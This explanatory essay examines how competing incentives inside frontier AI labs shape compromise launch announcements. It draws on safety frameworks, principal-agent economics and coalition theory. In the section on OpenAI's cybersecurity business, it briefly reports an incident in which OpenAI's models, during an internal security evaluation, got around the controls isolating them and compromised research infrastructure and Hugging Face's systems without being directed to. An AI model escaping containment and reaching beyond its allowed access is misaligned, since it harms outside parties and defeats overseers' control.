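# How conflicts of incentive inside AI labs shape their product announcements

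## Competing priorities in a frontier lab and what a compromise announcement is

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three earn money from their models, compete to release better ones, and have publicly promised to develop AI responsibly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) contrasts such promises with the labs' incentive, as businesses, to beat competitors and gain market share.

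Safety and commercial goals often fit together well enough. Felstead allows that safety can be profitable if customers demand it or if a lab fears costly regulation. The two conflict when a model is nearly ready and somebody wants another month to test it. The lab has to tell the public something, and sometimes it makes a compromise announcement, which sets out a middle course such as releasing the model to a few customers first, launching three weeks late, or leaving out one of the model's abilities.

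Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive deciding whether to release a product. Customers have a delivery date, and the company has reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, sales wants the release, and the chief financial officer expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma, a US delegate to an international AI standards committee, published this hypothetical two days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and he meant it as a question for potential investors.

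### Frameworks, thresholds, system cards and staged release

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI has a *Preparedness Framework*, and Google has a *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The testing nonprofit METR compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

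The labs wrote these rules for themselves, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as voluntary. Lawmakers have since drawn on such frameworks for parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a framework, that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two main ones, High and Critical. It does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it wants safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains Critical for computer security as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. A model would reach one of Google's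 thresholds if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly lower to get an early warning.

Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold takes judgement, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The decision is therefore open to argument, even when a launch may depend on it.

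A system card is a document in which a lab describes a model's abilities, the tests the lab ran and the safeguards it chose. Google calls its version a model card. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings under the Preparedness Framework with each frontier release. Labs can be candid in these documents. Anthropic (2026) reported in the cards for two Claude models, and again in a February 2026 notice, that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research ability. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a report on that model's potential for sabotage.

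In a staged release, a lab first limits who can use a model or what the model can do, then widens access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had begun releasing models first to select partners, and OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Google's framework gives the practice a formal basis. It allows a release to a small number of trusted testers without the usual capability assessment, provided the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk. When Google judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it also considers how wide the release is and what rival public models can already do. Google therefore treats a narrower launch as safer, which makes it an obvious compromise to offer a colleague who would otherwise object.

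### Who signs off

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company advises on which safeguards a model needs and whether it is safe enough to deploy. Senior management can approve or reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees those decisions, and management briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases. The arrangement may change, since OpenAI told Axios in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

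Anthropic splits the decision differently. Sharma, drawing on its filing and its policy, describes a Frontier Red Team that examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then have the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and how the lab will respond. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake who elect most of the board.

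According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and other forums review the applications built on those models. Its safety framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a procedure for escalating disputes, but does not name a person or office that makes the final decision.

OpenAI's safety reviewers advise the executives who make the decision, whereas at Anthropic one officer responsible for the safety policy shares in the decision. How much influence this gives the officer depends on what happens when the two signatories disagree, or when management, the board and the trust disagree. Sharma wants investors to ask what happens in these cases.

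### What each group stands to gain

Labs publish who reviews a release more readily than who earns a bonus for what. Any map of the rewards inside them therefore rests partly on inference from what each job is for. In outline:

| Group | Part in a launch | What earns pay, promotion or praise | Usually presses for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Make or share the final decision | Growth, market position, share value, keeping the company's promises | A launch they can defend to investors and staff |
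| Product and sales | Build the product, promise delivery | Users, contracts, the quarter's target | An early and wide release |
| Research | Train the model, report its results | Being first, standing among peers | A chance to show the model at full strength |
| Safety | Test for dangerous abilities, design safeguards | Harm avoided, flaws found before outsiders find them | More time, narrower access |
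| Security | Protect the model and the company's systems | An absence of thefts and break-ins | Tight control over who can reach the model |
| Policy | Deal with governments and the public | Official goodwill, workable rules | Terms and wording that officials can accept |
| Board | Oversees, and sometimes approves | The company's long-run health and its mission | Proof that management followed its own rules |

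Commercial rewards are the easiest to document. Sharma writes of safety teams left "arguing with people whose targets depend on the launch", and he advises boards to work out in advance how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and compensation.

Expectations of growth are high. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called that growth rate disappointing. Revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week. Sales staff know this figure well, although a delayed model puts only part of it at risk because older models continue to sell.

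Share value adds to these competing priorities. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. ABC News reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Anthropic planned its own listing for November. In *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, Barmann (2026) expected the year's technology listings to create new San Francisco billionaires, at least on paper.

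A safety researcher who owns stock in the lab gains from a successful launch, and a sales manager may have joined because of the mission. The terms "commercial side" and "safety side" therefore describe what people argue for in a given dispute, and one person can belong to both.

Researchers have unusual bargaining power because rival labs compete hard to hire them. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one AI specialist away from Apple in 2025 with a package worth more than $200 million. People in that position can act on concerns other than money. When OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left if the work had continued. If Freedman is right, the pause benefited OpenAI commercially by helping it keep staff.

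Safety work is harder to reward because harms that never happened can't be counted. According to OpenAI (2025), some of its safety staff write usage policies, monitor how people use the models, and act against abuse. Managers can see this activity, but the disasters it prevents don't appear in a quarterly report. ABC News similarly says that a public-benefit mission as a whole is much harder to measure than profit.

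A safety team's place in the company is not secure either. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Policy staff have to please several audiences at once. In its share filing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that its stance on safety could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). After reading the filing, Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

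The board must weigh the widest range of interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A director can cite that duty to support or oppose a launch.

### What counts as a compromise announcement

A compromise announcement is a public statement about a product whose terms partly satisfy each of two or more competing priorities within the lab.

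The terms of an announcement are everything it settles: the release date, who gets access, which abilities are enabled, what the lab promises and on what condition, and the wording. Priorities compete when the lab cannot fully satisfy all of them in the same launch. If a model passes every test on schedule, everyone gets what they wanted, so its announcement is not a compromise even if it includes extensive safety results. In a compromise, each side gets some of what it wanted but not all. That excludes launching to everyone on the original date with nothing the safety side asked for, which is a complete win for the commercial side, and shelving the model permanently, which is a complete win for the safety side.

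A reader can apply the definition by working out what each side would have announced on its own, then comparing both versions with the actual terms. The definition doesn't require a negotiation. A chief executive who cares about both revenue and safety could weigh them alone and arrive at the same text as two departments that argued over it.

To illustrate the usual forms, suppose a lab is about to release a model called Heron and some of its staff want to wait.

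- A delay with an end date: "Heron will arrive on 14 March instead of 21 February, after three more weeks of security testing."
- Limited first users: "Two hundred hospitals and universities can use Heron from today, and everyone else can join the waiting list."
- A restricted ability: "All subscribers get Heron today, without its tool for probing computer networks."
- A launch paired with a safety pledge: "Heron is out today, and we are giving $50 million to outside research on its risks."
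- A conditional promise: "We will open Heron to the public once independent testers confirm that its safeguards hold."
- Wording that each side can read its own way: "We will release Heron broadly as soon as we responsibly can."

Real announcements often combine these forms of compromise, which differ in how much they deliver. Anyone can check a date, a list of users or a missing tool. A pledge of research money doesn't change the launch itself, so it satisfies only those on the safety side who wanted the research. A vague sentence may not be a compromise. Sales can quote the word "soon" and the safety team "responsibly", but the lab has yet to decide anything. The sentence counts as a compromise if each side wanted, among other things, to have that line on the public record.

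Staged release overlaps with two of these forms but isn't the same as either. Google expands its products to new languages and regions in phases so that it has time to deal with each. A lab may also start small to catch ordinary bugs, which the sales team wants too. A staged release is a compromise only if someone in the lab wanted a wider launch and someone else wanted a narrower one or none.

Suppose that everyone wants to launch Heron on time, but it slips by a month only because the lab is short of computing capacity. The safety team may use the month for extra tests, but it got that time by luck. The announcement is not a compromise, because no one gave anything up to provide the extra month.

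A launch limited by a chip shortage is a compromise if the shortage forces the lab to choose between its own priorities. For example, a lab might have enough chips either to serve all its customers or to serve half of them and finish its safety tests. If it announces a half-sized launch so that it can finish the tests, it has traded customer access for safety testing. Such a shortage is realistic, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

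A government restriction works in a similar way. If a regulator forbids the lab to sell Heron abroad, the lab is reporting a legal fact when it announces the restriction. Some staff may be delighted, but the lab had no other lawful terms to offer. If the order covers one ability and the lab withholds two, however, the second restriction is the lab's own decision and may well be a compromise.

Delaying a model for a voluntary government review is also a choice. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both have to navigate a federal review process that is voluntary and whose details are not public. If a lab's policy staff wanted the government's goodwill and its sales staff wanted to launch on schedule, a short delay followed by a launch gives each group something it wanted.

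## Why people in the same lab pull in different directions

A product manager and a safety researcher who argue about a launch date may stand to gain from different outcomes. They may also disagree about how dangerous the model is, or how much danger is acceptable. These disputes sound much the same in a meeting, but only the first is a conflict of incentive. Changing people's pay will not settle a disagreement about what the model can do.

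### Incentives, facts and values

Suppose the lab with the imaginary model Heron could earn an extra $60 million by launching three weeks early. Skipping three weeks of tests creates a 1 in 100 chance that a missed flaw lets criminals do $5 billion of damage to other companies. The expected damage is $50 million, so the early launch comes out slightly ahead if we count only dollars.

The product manager has a conflict of incentive because the manager's bonus depends on the $60 million and does not shrink if strangers lose $5 billion. The test is whether the manager and the safety researcher would still argue if they got the same money, promotion and credit whatever the launch date. If they would not, their rewards were driving the argument.

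If the researcher puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 50, the expected damage doubles to $100 million and the early launch looks like a mistake. This is a disagreement about facts, and the test is whether the two people's estimates converge once both have the same results and enough time to go through them.

A disagreement about values remains after both tests, and no further experiment on Heron could resolve it. The manager and the researcher might agree on 1 in 100 and have no bonus at stake, but the researcher might still object that the damage would fall on companies that get none of the $60 million.

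Incentives and beliefs are hard to separate because rewards affect what people believe. A manager who will lose a bonus over a delay has a reason to find a lower estimate of risk convincing, and a researcher who built a reputation on finding dangers has a reason to doubt it. Both can be sincere. Equalizing pay just before a launch would not undo beliefs formed over years. People also choose jobs that suit their existing opinions, so optimistic salespeople might stay optimistic on a flat salary.

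Labs are unlikely to run these tests as experiments, but there are rough substitutes. If two members of one safety team have the same pay and stock but disagree about a launch, their rewards can't explain the disagreement. If someone changes sides soon after moving from safety to product, rewards are a plausible cause, though the person may also have learned something in the new job. Outside testers who gain nothing from either launch date can help resolve disputes about facts. For disputes about values, someone with authority has to decide, or the groups have to reach a bargain.

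### One worker, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how rewards misdirect work. In most earlier models, the worker had a single task, so a bonus only had to make the worker try harder. A worker with several tasks must also divide effort among them, and a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity, writing and speech. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed test answers to a geography class in 1989 to get a better performance rating. Factory workers on piece rates are similarly tempted to make more goods of lower quality, or to wear out the machines.

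A small version of the model shows the mechanism. Holmstrom and Milgrom leave the cost of effort in a general form, so the formula and numbers below are only an illustration. An engineer divides effort between shipping, *s*, and safety checking, *q*, at a personal cost of

½(*s*² + *q*²) + γ*sq*.

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the one before. The last term makes the tasks compete. When γ is above zero, an engineer who is already busy shipping finds an extra hour of checking harder. The lab pays *b_s* for each unit of shipping and *b_q* for each unit of checking. The engineer adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more just equals its cost:

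*b_s* = *s* + γ*q* and *b_q* = *q* + γ*s*.

Solving the two equations gives

*s* = (*b_s* − γ*b_q*)/(1 − γ²) and *q* = (*b_q* − γ*b_s*)/(1 − γ²).

The reward for shipping appears in the formula for checking with a minus sign. A lab can therefore reduce its safety checking without touching the reward for it, simply by paying more for shipping. (If the formula gives a negative number, the engineer does no checking and the shipping effort is just *b_s*.) With γ = 0.5, the results are:

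| Reward for shipping | Reward for checking | Shipping effort | Checking effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.27 |

In the top row, the lab pays a reasonable rate for checking and gets none. Cutting the shipping reward to 0.6 restores some checking, but shipping falls by more than half. Raising the checking reward to 0.7 produces the same amount of checking and reduces shipping much less. On these figures, a lab would prefer to pay more for safety.

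A lab has to measure checking before it can pay for it. It is easy to tell whether a launch happened, but a month without incidents may mean either that the engineer checked well or that nobody attacked. A bonus based on such a poor measure depends partly on luck, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers dislike risk in their pay. The lab must compensate each worker for that risk by an amount equal to half the worker's risk aversion, times the variance of the measure, times the square of the reward rate.

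If an engineer's risk aversion is 1 and the variance of the safety measure is 2, a lab that sets a reward of 0.7 for checking must compensate the engineer 0.49 for the risk, while the engineer's expected bonus for checking is only about 0.19. With a precise measure whose variance is 0.1, the compensation would be about 0.02. Safety work can therefore lose out even in a lab whose managers value it, because it is expensive to reward when the measure is imprecise.

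This also makes strong rewards for shipping less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding an activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. The best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. That result requires workers who will do a reasonable job without a bonus. The simple version above assumes that engineers dislike all effort, so an engineer on a fixed wage would do nothing.

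Employers can also use rules instead of rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat a restriction on what workers may do as a substitute for a bonus, and expect more restrictions where performance is hard to assess. A safety framework fits this description fairly well. A rule against launching untested models works even if nobody can say how much good the testing did.

"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) recommends that a firm give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the worker whose tasks are easy to measure. A lab that followed this advice would tie the product group's pay closely to measured results and pay the safety group something close to a fixed salary. Engineers would no longer have to choose between shipping and checking. But if the product group needs the safety group's approval to launch, that choice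 becomes an argument between the two groups.

The model doesn't cover who has the authority to approve a launch, and it takes the employer's goals as given. If most of the damage from a bad release falls on outsiders, a lab could design its bonuses perfectly for its own purposes and still do too little checking. The model also doesn't allow for honest disagreement about the danger.

The illustration also assumes that γ is positive. But checking sometimes makes shipping easier, for example when an early test saves a team from rebuilding a product later, and γ is then negative. With γ at −0.5 and the rewards in the top row of the table, checking effort would be 1.33 instead of zero, and a bigger reward for shipping would increase checking further. Some disagreements about safety are really about whether γ is positive or negative, which is a question of fact.

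### Staff who care about the mission

Many people join a frontier lab because they believe in its stated mission. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) analyzed how such belief affects pay. They had schools, hospitals and public agencies in mind, where a doctor may want to save lives and a teacher may care which curriculum the school follows.

In one economic model, a worker's effort is the probability that a project succeeds. A worker who cares about the mission gets satisfaction from success on top of any bonus, and chooses effort equal to the bonus plus the satisfaction. Unless the worker has a very good job offer elsewhere, the employer does best to set the bonus at half the gap between how much it values success and how much the worker does. A worker who values success more than the employer does gets no bonus.

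If success is worth 0.6 to the employer, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3. A worker who values the mission at 0.2 gets a smaller bonus, 0.2, and supplies more effort, 0.4. The employer gets more work for a smaller bonus, but only while the worker believes in the mission. If the worker stops believing and the bonus stays the same, effort drops to 0.2, below the 0.3 supplied by the worker who cares only about money.

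When workers have good outside offers, the market sets the total that they must receive. Besley and Ghatak find that the bonus then equals this market rate minus a discount for motivation. Top AI researchers are probably in this position, given how hard rival labs compete to hire them. If a lab's researchers stop believing in its mission, the lab has to make up the discount in cash or lose them.

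Belief in the mission can also partly solve the multitask problem. Suppose the engineer in the top row of the table privately values each unit of checking at 0.3. Adding the official reward of 0.5 brings the total to 0.8, and checking rises from zero to 0.4 without the lab having to measure anything. A lab that relies on this depends on its employees' consciences for safety work, and would quickly lose that work if they came to think management was not serious.

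Besley and Ghatak warn that matching employers and staff by their convictions can entrench conservatism and resistance to change, and that staff at public agencies may lose motivation when politicians impose policies on them. The same could happen in a company that hires people to make AI safe and later asks them to support a new line of business. Motivated people also don't all share one mission. Besley and Ghatak's model has two kinds of committed worker, each of whom gets less satisfaction from serving the other's cause. In an AI lab, one researcher may want to put powerful tools into good hands while another wants to keep such tools scarce, and paying them equally would not resolve that disagreement.

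### What practitioners report

Most studies that ask people in technology companies about these conflicts concern "responsible AI", a label for company work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners in 19 organisations, mostly held in late 2019. Eleven were doing the work outside their official jobs, and some volunteers could not see how to fit it into a performance review. Most of the interviewees said one of their biggest problems was the lack of measures that captured the work's real effect.

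*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It describes a shift in companies' responsible-AI work from improvised advocacy to dedicated roles and routine procedures. But more than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe teams that are too small and deadlines that product groups set. Many studies also report that leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

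That figure counts papers and does not measure how common the problem is across companies. Interviews supplied the evidence in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Many participants do responsible-AI work themselves and naturally want more support for it, as sales staff probably would for theirs. Still, the complaint turns up from 2019 to 2025, in different countries and kinds of company, and the multitask model predicts it.

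Deng and colleagues found that some companies now include the quality of safety documentation in employees' performance targets, which encourages people to write it. Practitioners in other studies worry that documentation is turning into box-ticking. Managers can count paperwork more easily than other safety work, so rewarding it may draw effort away from the deeper testing it is supposed to describe.

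Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, five of which mainly served businesses and three of which ran social media. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports that when their work reached product teams, these staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem may mean removing a feature or changing a release date, while measuring it need not interfere with anyone's work. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

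In one case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the function as an exciting feature to sell. After some back and forth, the teams compromised. The product team kept the function and accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The product team made the final decisions throughout, which may explain why it gave way on the parts it cared about less.

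Staff in these companies learned to present their concerns as legal risks or product quality problems, or to present fixes as a way out of a public crisis. A lawyer who said that regulation required a change could overrule reluctant executives. Staff who appealed to quality were claiming that safer products are also better ones. A product manager working on fairness told the interviewers that when there was no legal risk and a fix would clearly hurt the product, it was virtually impossible to get the fix made. Some teams tried to change the incentives directly by agreeing on joint performance targets with product groups.

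Some of the disagreement in these accounts has causes other than incentives. Many product leaders regarded the harms as hypothetical, which is partly a disagreement about facts. Several ethics specialists thought product managers should make the final decision, because users' benefits and costs also mattered. One of them considered this the right arrangement despite being frustrated that product teams cut corners.

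Researchers have given product managers less attention. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers, most of them in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles. A manager they call Jae wanted a promotion but could not get one without launching a product: "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff." Other staff often treat product managers as the gatekeepers of ethical decisions, but the managers mostly thought they were upholding standards set higher up. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the risks.

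In the survey, 37 percent named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, while 77 percent said it was unclear what responsibility looked like. This is a problem for any explanation based on rewards alone, because a bonus can't do much to advance a goal that nobody has defined. The finding also fits the multitask model in a way, because an undefined goal is very hard to measure.

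Respondents more often did things that required less help from others. Some 47 percent had taken steps to protect private data, which one person can do without much trouble. Only 14 percent had carried out adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make a system misbehave. Smith and colleagues found that clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices they examined, after allowing for company size and industry. The exceptions were protecting data and being open about how a system works, both of which one person can do alone.

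Company policies had the strongest link to adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues put the odds of testing about 14 times higher where a company had a policy on generative AI. Odds exaggerate the difference in how many people test. If 3 percent would test without a policy, 14 times the odds means about 31 percent would test with one, or ten times as many. Only about 43 respondents had done any testing, so the estimate is rough. The survey also relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show whether policies and incentives caused the behaviour or whether careful companies just have more of all three. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company helped to recruit the interviewees.

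### From ethics teams to frontier safety teams

None of this research set out to study safety teams at frontier labs. Ahlawat and colleagues studied eight anonymous companies, and their interviews predate most of the current safety frameworks. In Smith and colleagues' survey, only a fifth of respondents worked in information technology, and many used AI tools at work without building any.

Safety staff at a frontier lab are in some ways in a stronger position than a corporate ethics team, which usually has to persuade a product manager who is free to say no. The lab has published thresholds that are supposed to delay a launch, and at Anthropic the officer responsible for the safety policy shares in the final decision. Frontier researchers can also threaten to leave for a competitor.

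Some dangers are easier to measure than others. A lab can record whether a model broke into a practice network, and that result is harder to dismiss than a warning about a vague social harm. But the test is imperfect, since a model that failed to break in might succeed with better instructions.

Deadline pressure probably carries over to frontier labs with little change, because they also promise products to customers and compete with rivals. Dependence on the goodwill of senior leaders probably carries over as well. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight", and several of their interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part. The disputed reports about OpenAI's preparedness team in July 2026 show that frontier staff have similar worries. The older studies are therefore a fair guide to the direction in which rewards push people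 inside a frontier lab. It is hard to infer from them how often the safety side loses, because that depends on powers that ordinary ethics teams never had.

### Cybersecurity as a business at OpenAI

In November 2026, a dispute at OpenAI became public involving an ability that was both dangerous and for sale. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was steering the company toward the security business. According to the same report, Brockman had called Denise Dresser, then the chief revenue officer, in August to say that Dresser's time at the company was ending. Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, had held the post for eight months.

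A revenue chief's departure is not in itself evidence of a quarrel about safety, nor does it show which side Dresser or anyone else would take. There is stronger evidence that OpenAI is moving toward security products. Sabin (2026) reported on 3 September, in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, that Brockman was expected to announce wider access to the company's tools for critical infrastructure. In December OpenAI introduced a service that scans binaries, the compiled code that runs on a machine, for hidden security flaws in hardware devices. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is launching a 'binary scanning service' to help businesses* that security products could become an important source of revenue as the company planned for a possible stock-market listing in 2027.

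A model that can find an unknown flaw in a router is equally useful to the router's maker and to a thief. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy paper of 21 October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that the abilities that help defenders find and fix weaknesses can also help attackers. Every improvement in these abilities makes the product more valuable and brings the model closer to the company's own Critical threshold for computer security.

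According to the paper, the world is in a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can gain an advantage if they get advanced AI before strong offensive tools become widespread. If so, delay is itself dangerous. A salesperson with a target to meet has an obvious reason to find this argument attractive, but a safety researcher with no interest in the revenue might find it attractive too. Someone's support for a wide release of security tools is therefore weak evidence of their motives.

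The tests for incentives, facts and values at least help identify what one would need to know. How long the window will last is a question of fact that depends on how soon attackers get comparable models elsewhere. Whether protecting a thousand companies justifies arming a few criminals is a question of values. For the equal-pay test, one would need to know whether the same people would press as hard for wide access if OpenAI gave the tools away, which the public record does not show.

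Selling security changes which safety work is easy to reward. OpenAI can count the flaws it finds in a customer's router, for example, and bill for them, so this part of preventing harm is no longer hard to measure. Keeping its own models under control is still as hard to price as before, because no customer is billed for that work. OpenAI describes an incident in which its models, running with reduced safeguards during an internal security evaluation, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

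## How a divided firm reaches a decision

A lab whose staff disagree about selling a security tool still has to decide whether to sell it, when and to whom. Most economic models of authority assume that the boss picks a decision and everyone carries it out. In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Gibbons (2019) traces the main alternative back to James March, an organisation theorist who began describing business firms as political bodies in the early 1960s.

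### The firm as a coalition

March set out the idea in a 1962 paper, "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition", and developed it a year later with Richard Cyert in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They wrote that "people (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." On this view, "the lab wants growth" means that some people in the lab want growth and the others have gone along with it for now, usually in return for something.

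In this theory, a coalition is the set of groups with different goals whose continued agreement keeps the firm running. In a frontier lab, it would include researchers, sales staff, safety staff, investors and perhaps chip suppliers. The groups don't need to share a purpose as long as each would rather stay than leave.

March called the executive a "political broker". He doubted that an executive could end conflicts by paying everyone off or by getting them to agree on a higher goal. Frontier labs have many higher goals, but the head of sales and the head of safety can both sincerely want AI to benefit everyone and still disagree about whether the imaginary model Heron should launch on 21 February.

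The executive can offer a "side payment", which for Cyert and March could be money, personal treatment or authority, but was very often a commitment about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. The dean has to rely on a promise because colleagues often can't write an enforceable contract about future decisions.

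Suppose Heron's safety team accepts the launch date because the chief executive promises six weeks of testing for the next model. The promise settles this dispute but also limits how soon the lab can launch next year. Cyert and March thought that firms acquire their goals largely through such bargains. A lab's safety policy may therefore consist partly of promises executives had to make to launch earlier products, although founders who believed in safety from the start could have written the same policy.

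Such agreements can break down. *Organizational Adaptation Under Goal Multiplicity* (2025) argues that new or changing goals can unsettle a coalition, so that it needs new members and the old ones have to bargain again. OpenAI's move into security products may be an example. Companies that run critical infrastructure would become important customers, and they would have their own views on who else should get the tools.

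Cyert and March also expected departments to slant the information they pass on, and colleagues in other departments to adjust for it. If sales habitually doubles its estimate of what a delay would cost, a sensible chief executive halves the figure. But a chief executive who halves every warning will treat a safety researcher's honest report of a 1 in 50 chance of disaster as 1 in 100. In the earlier example, that error is enough to make a mistaken early launch look like a slightly profitable gamble.

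### Deciding without agreeing on goals

Cyert and March called the ways firms act without settling which goal comes first "quasi-resolution of conflict." *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, explains that the theory assumes people in a firm never truly align their goals. Researchers therefore look for the habits that let a firm function anyway.

One habit is local rationality, in which each department solves only its own part of a problem. The safety team decides whether Heron has crossed a capability threshold, the security team decides whether thieves could steal it, and the product team sets the price. Each can reach a sensible answer without weighing revenue against risk, but the answers may conflict. The product team might promise customers instant access the same week the safety team decides that a person must review every sensitive request, and nobody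 may notice until someone drafts the announcement.

Some firms go further and separate the groups in conflict. The review describes research by Joseph and Wilson on Motorola, where an established unit saw a new technology as a threat while the division developing it saw an opportunity. Separating them let each concentrate on its own technology. An AI lab would find it hard to separate its product and safety staff in this way, because both work on the same model.

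Under acceptable-level rules, a firm sets a minimum standard for each goal and accepts any plan that meets them all, even if it isn't the best one. Heron might have to launch by the end of the quarter, block 99 percent of dangerous requests in tests, and cost less than a set amount to run. Nobody has to say how many dangerous requests a week of revenue is worth. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks work in much the same way. But if Heron blocks only 97 percent of the requests with a week of the quarter left, no plan passes, and the lab must weigh safety against revenue after all and either launch late or lower the standard.

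Firms also attend to conflicting goals one at a time. A lab might rush Heron out in February because a rival has just launched, spend March on safeguards after criminals misuse the model, and widen access in May because revenue is below target. Each side gets its way for a while, and nobody compares the two goals directly. A lab can also address both goals in one announcement by pausing a product and giving the date it will restart.

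Henrich Greve, an organisation theorist whom the review quotes, argues that pursuing goals in order of priority saves mental effort and reduces political strife, but may lead to worse decisions. Greve and others also found that firms responded to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when a higher-priority goal was going well. If a lab puts revenue first, it would therefore give safety most of its attention in quarters when revenue is strong.

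Cyert and March's other device was slack, meaning resources beyond what the firm needs to keep going. They thought it built up without anyone planning it. A lab with idle chips can serve every customer and run extra tests, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Frontier labs can raise a great deal of money, but their demand for computing power suggests that they have little of the slack that would settle a dispute over testing.

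These habits are least useful when the goals directly conflict. The review acknowledges that research on taking goals in turn makes the strong assumption that the order of priority is stable and uncontested. It also leaves open what happens when meeting one goal means failing another. Heron can't launch to the public on both 21 February and 14 March, so somebody has to choose or the two sides have to bargain.

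### Results that nobody intended

When many people bargain at once, the result may be one that none of them intended. The political scientist Graham Allison (1969) argued this in an article on the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Analysts usually explained a government's actions by its goals, and Allison proposed two other models.

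In Allison's organisational model, governments act through large organisations that follow established routines. It borrows quasi-resolution and sequential attention from Cyert and March. Allison's political model treats an action as the result of "compromise, coalition, competition, and confusion" among officials who hold different jobs and see different sides of a problem. Each official contributes a part of the action, and the combined result can be something none of them would have chosen.

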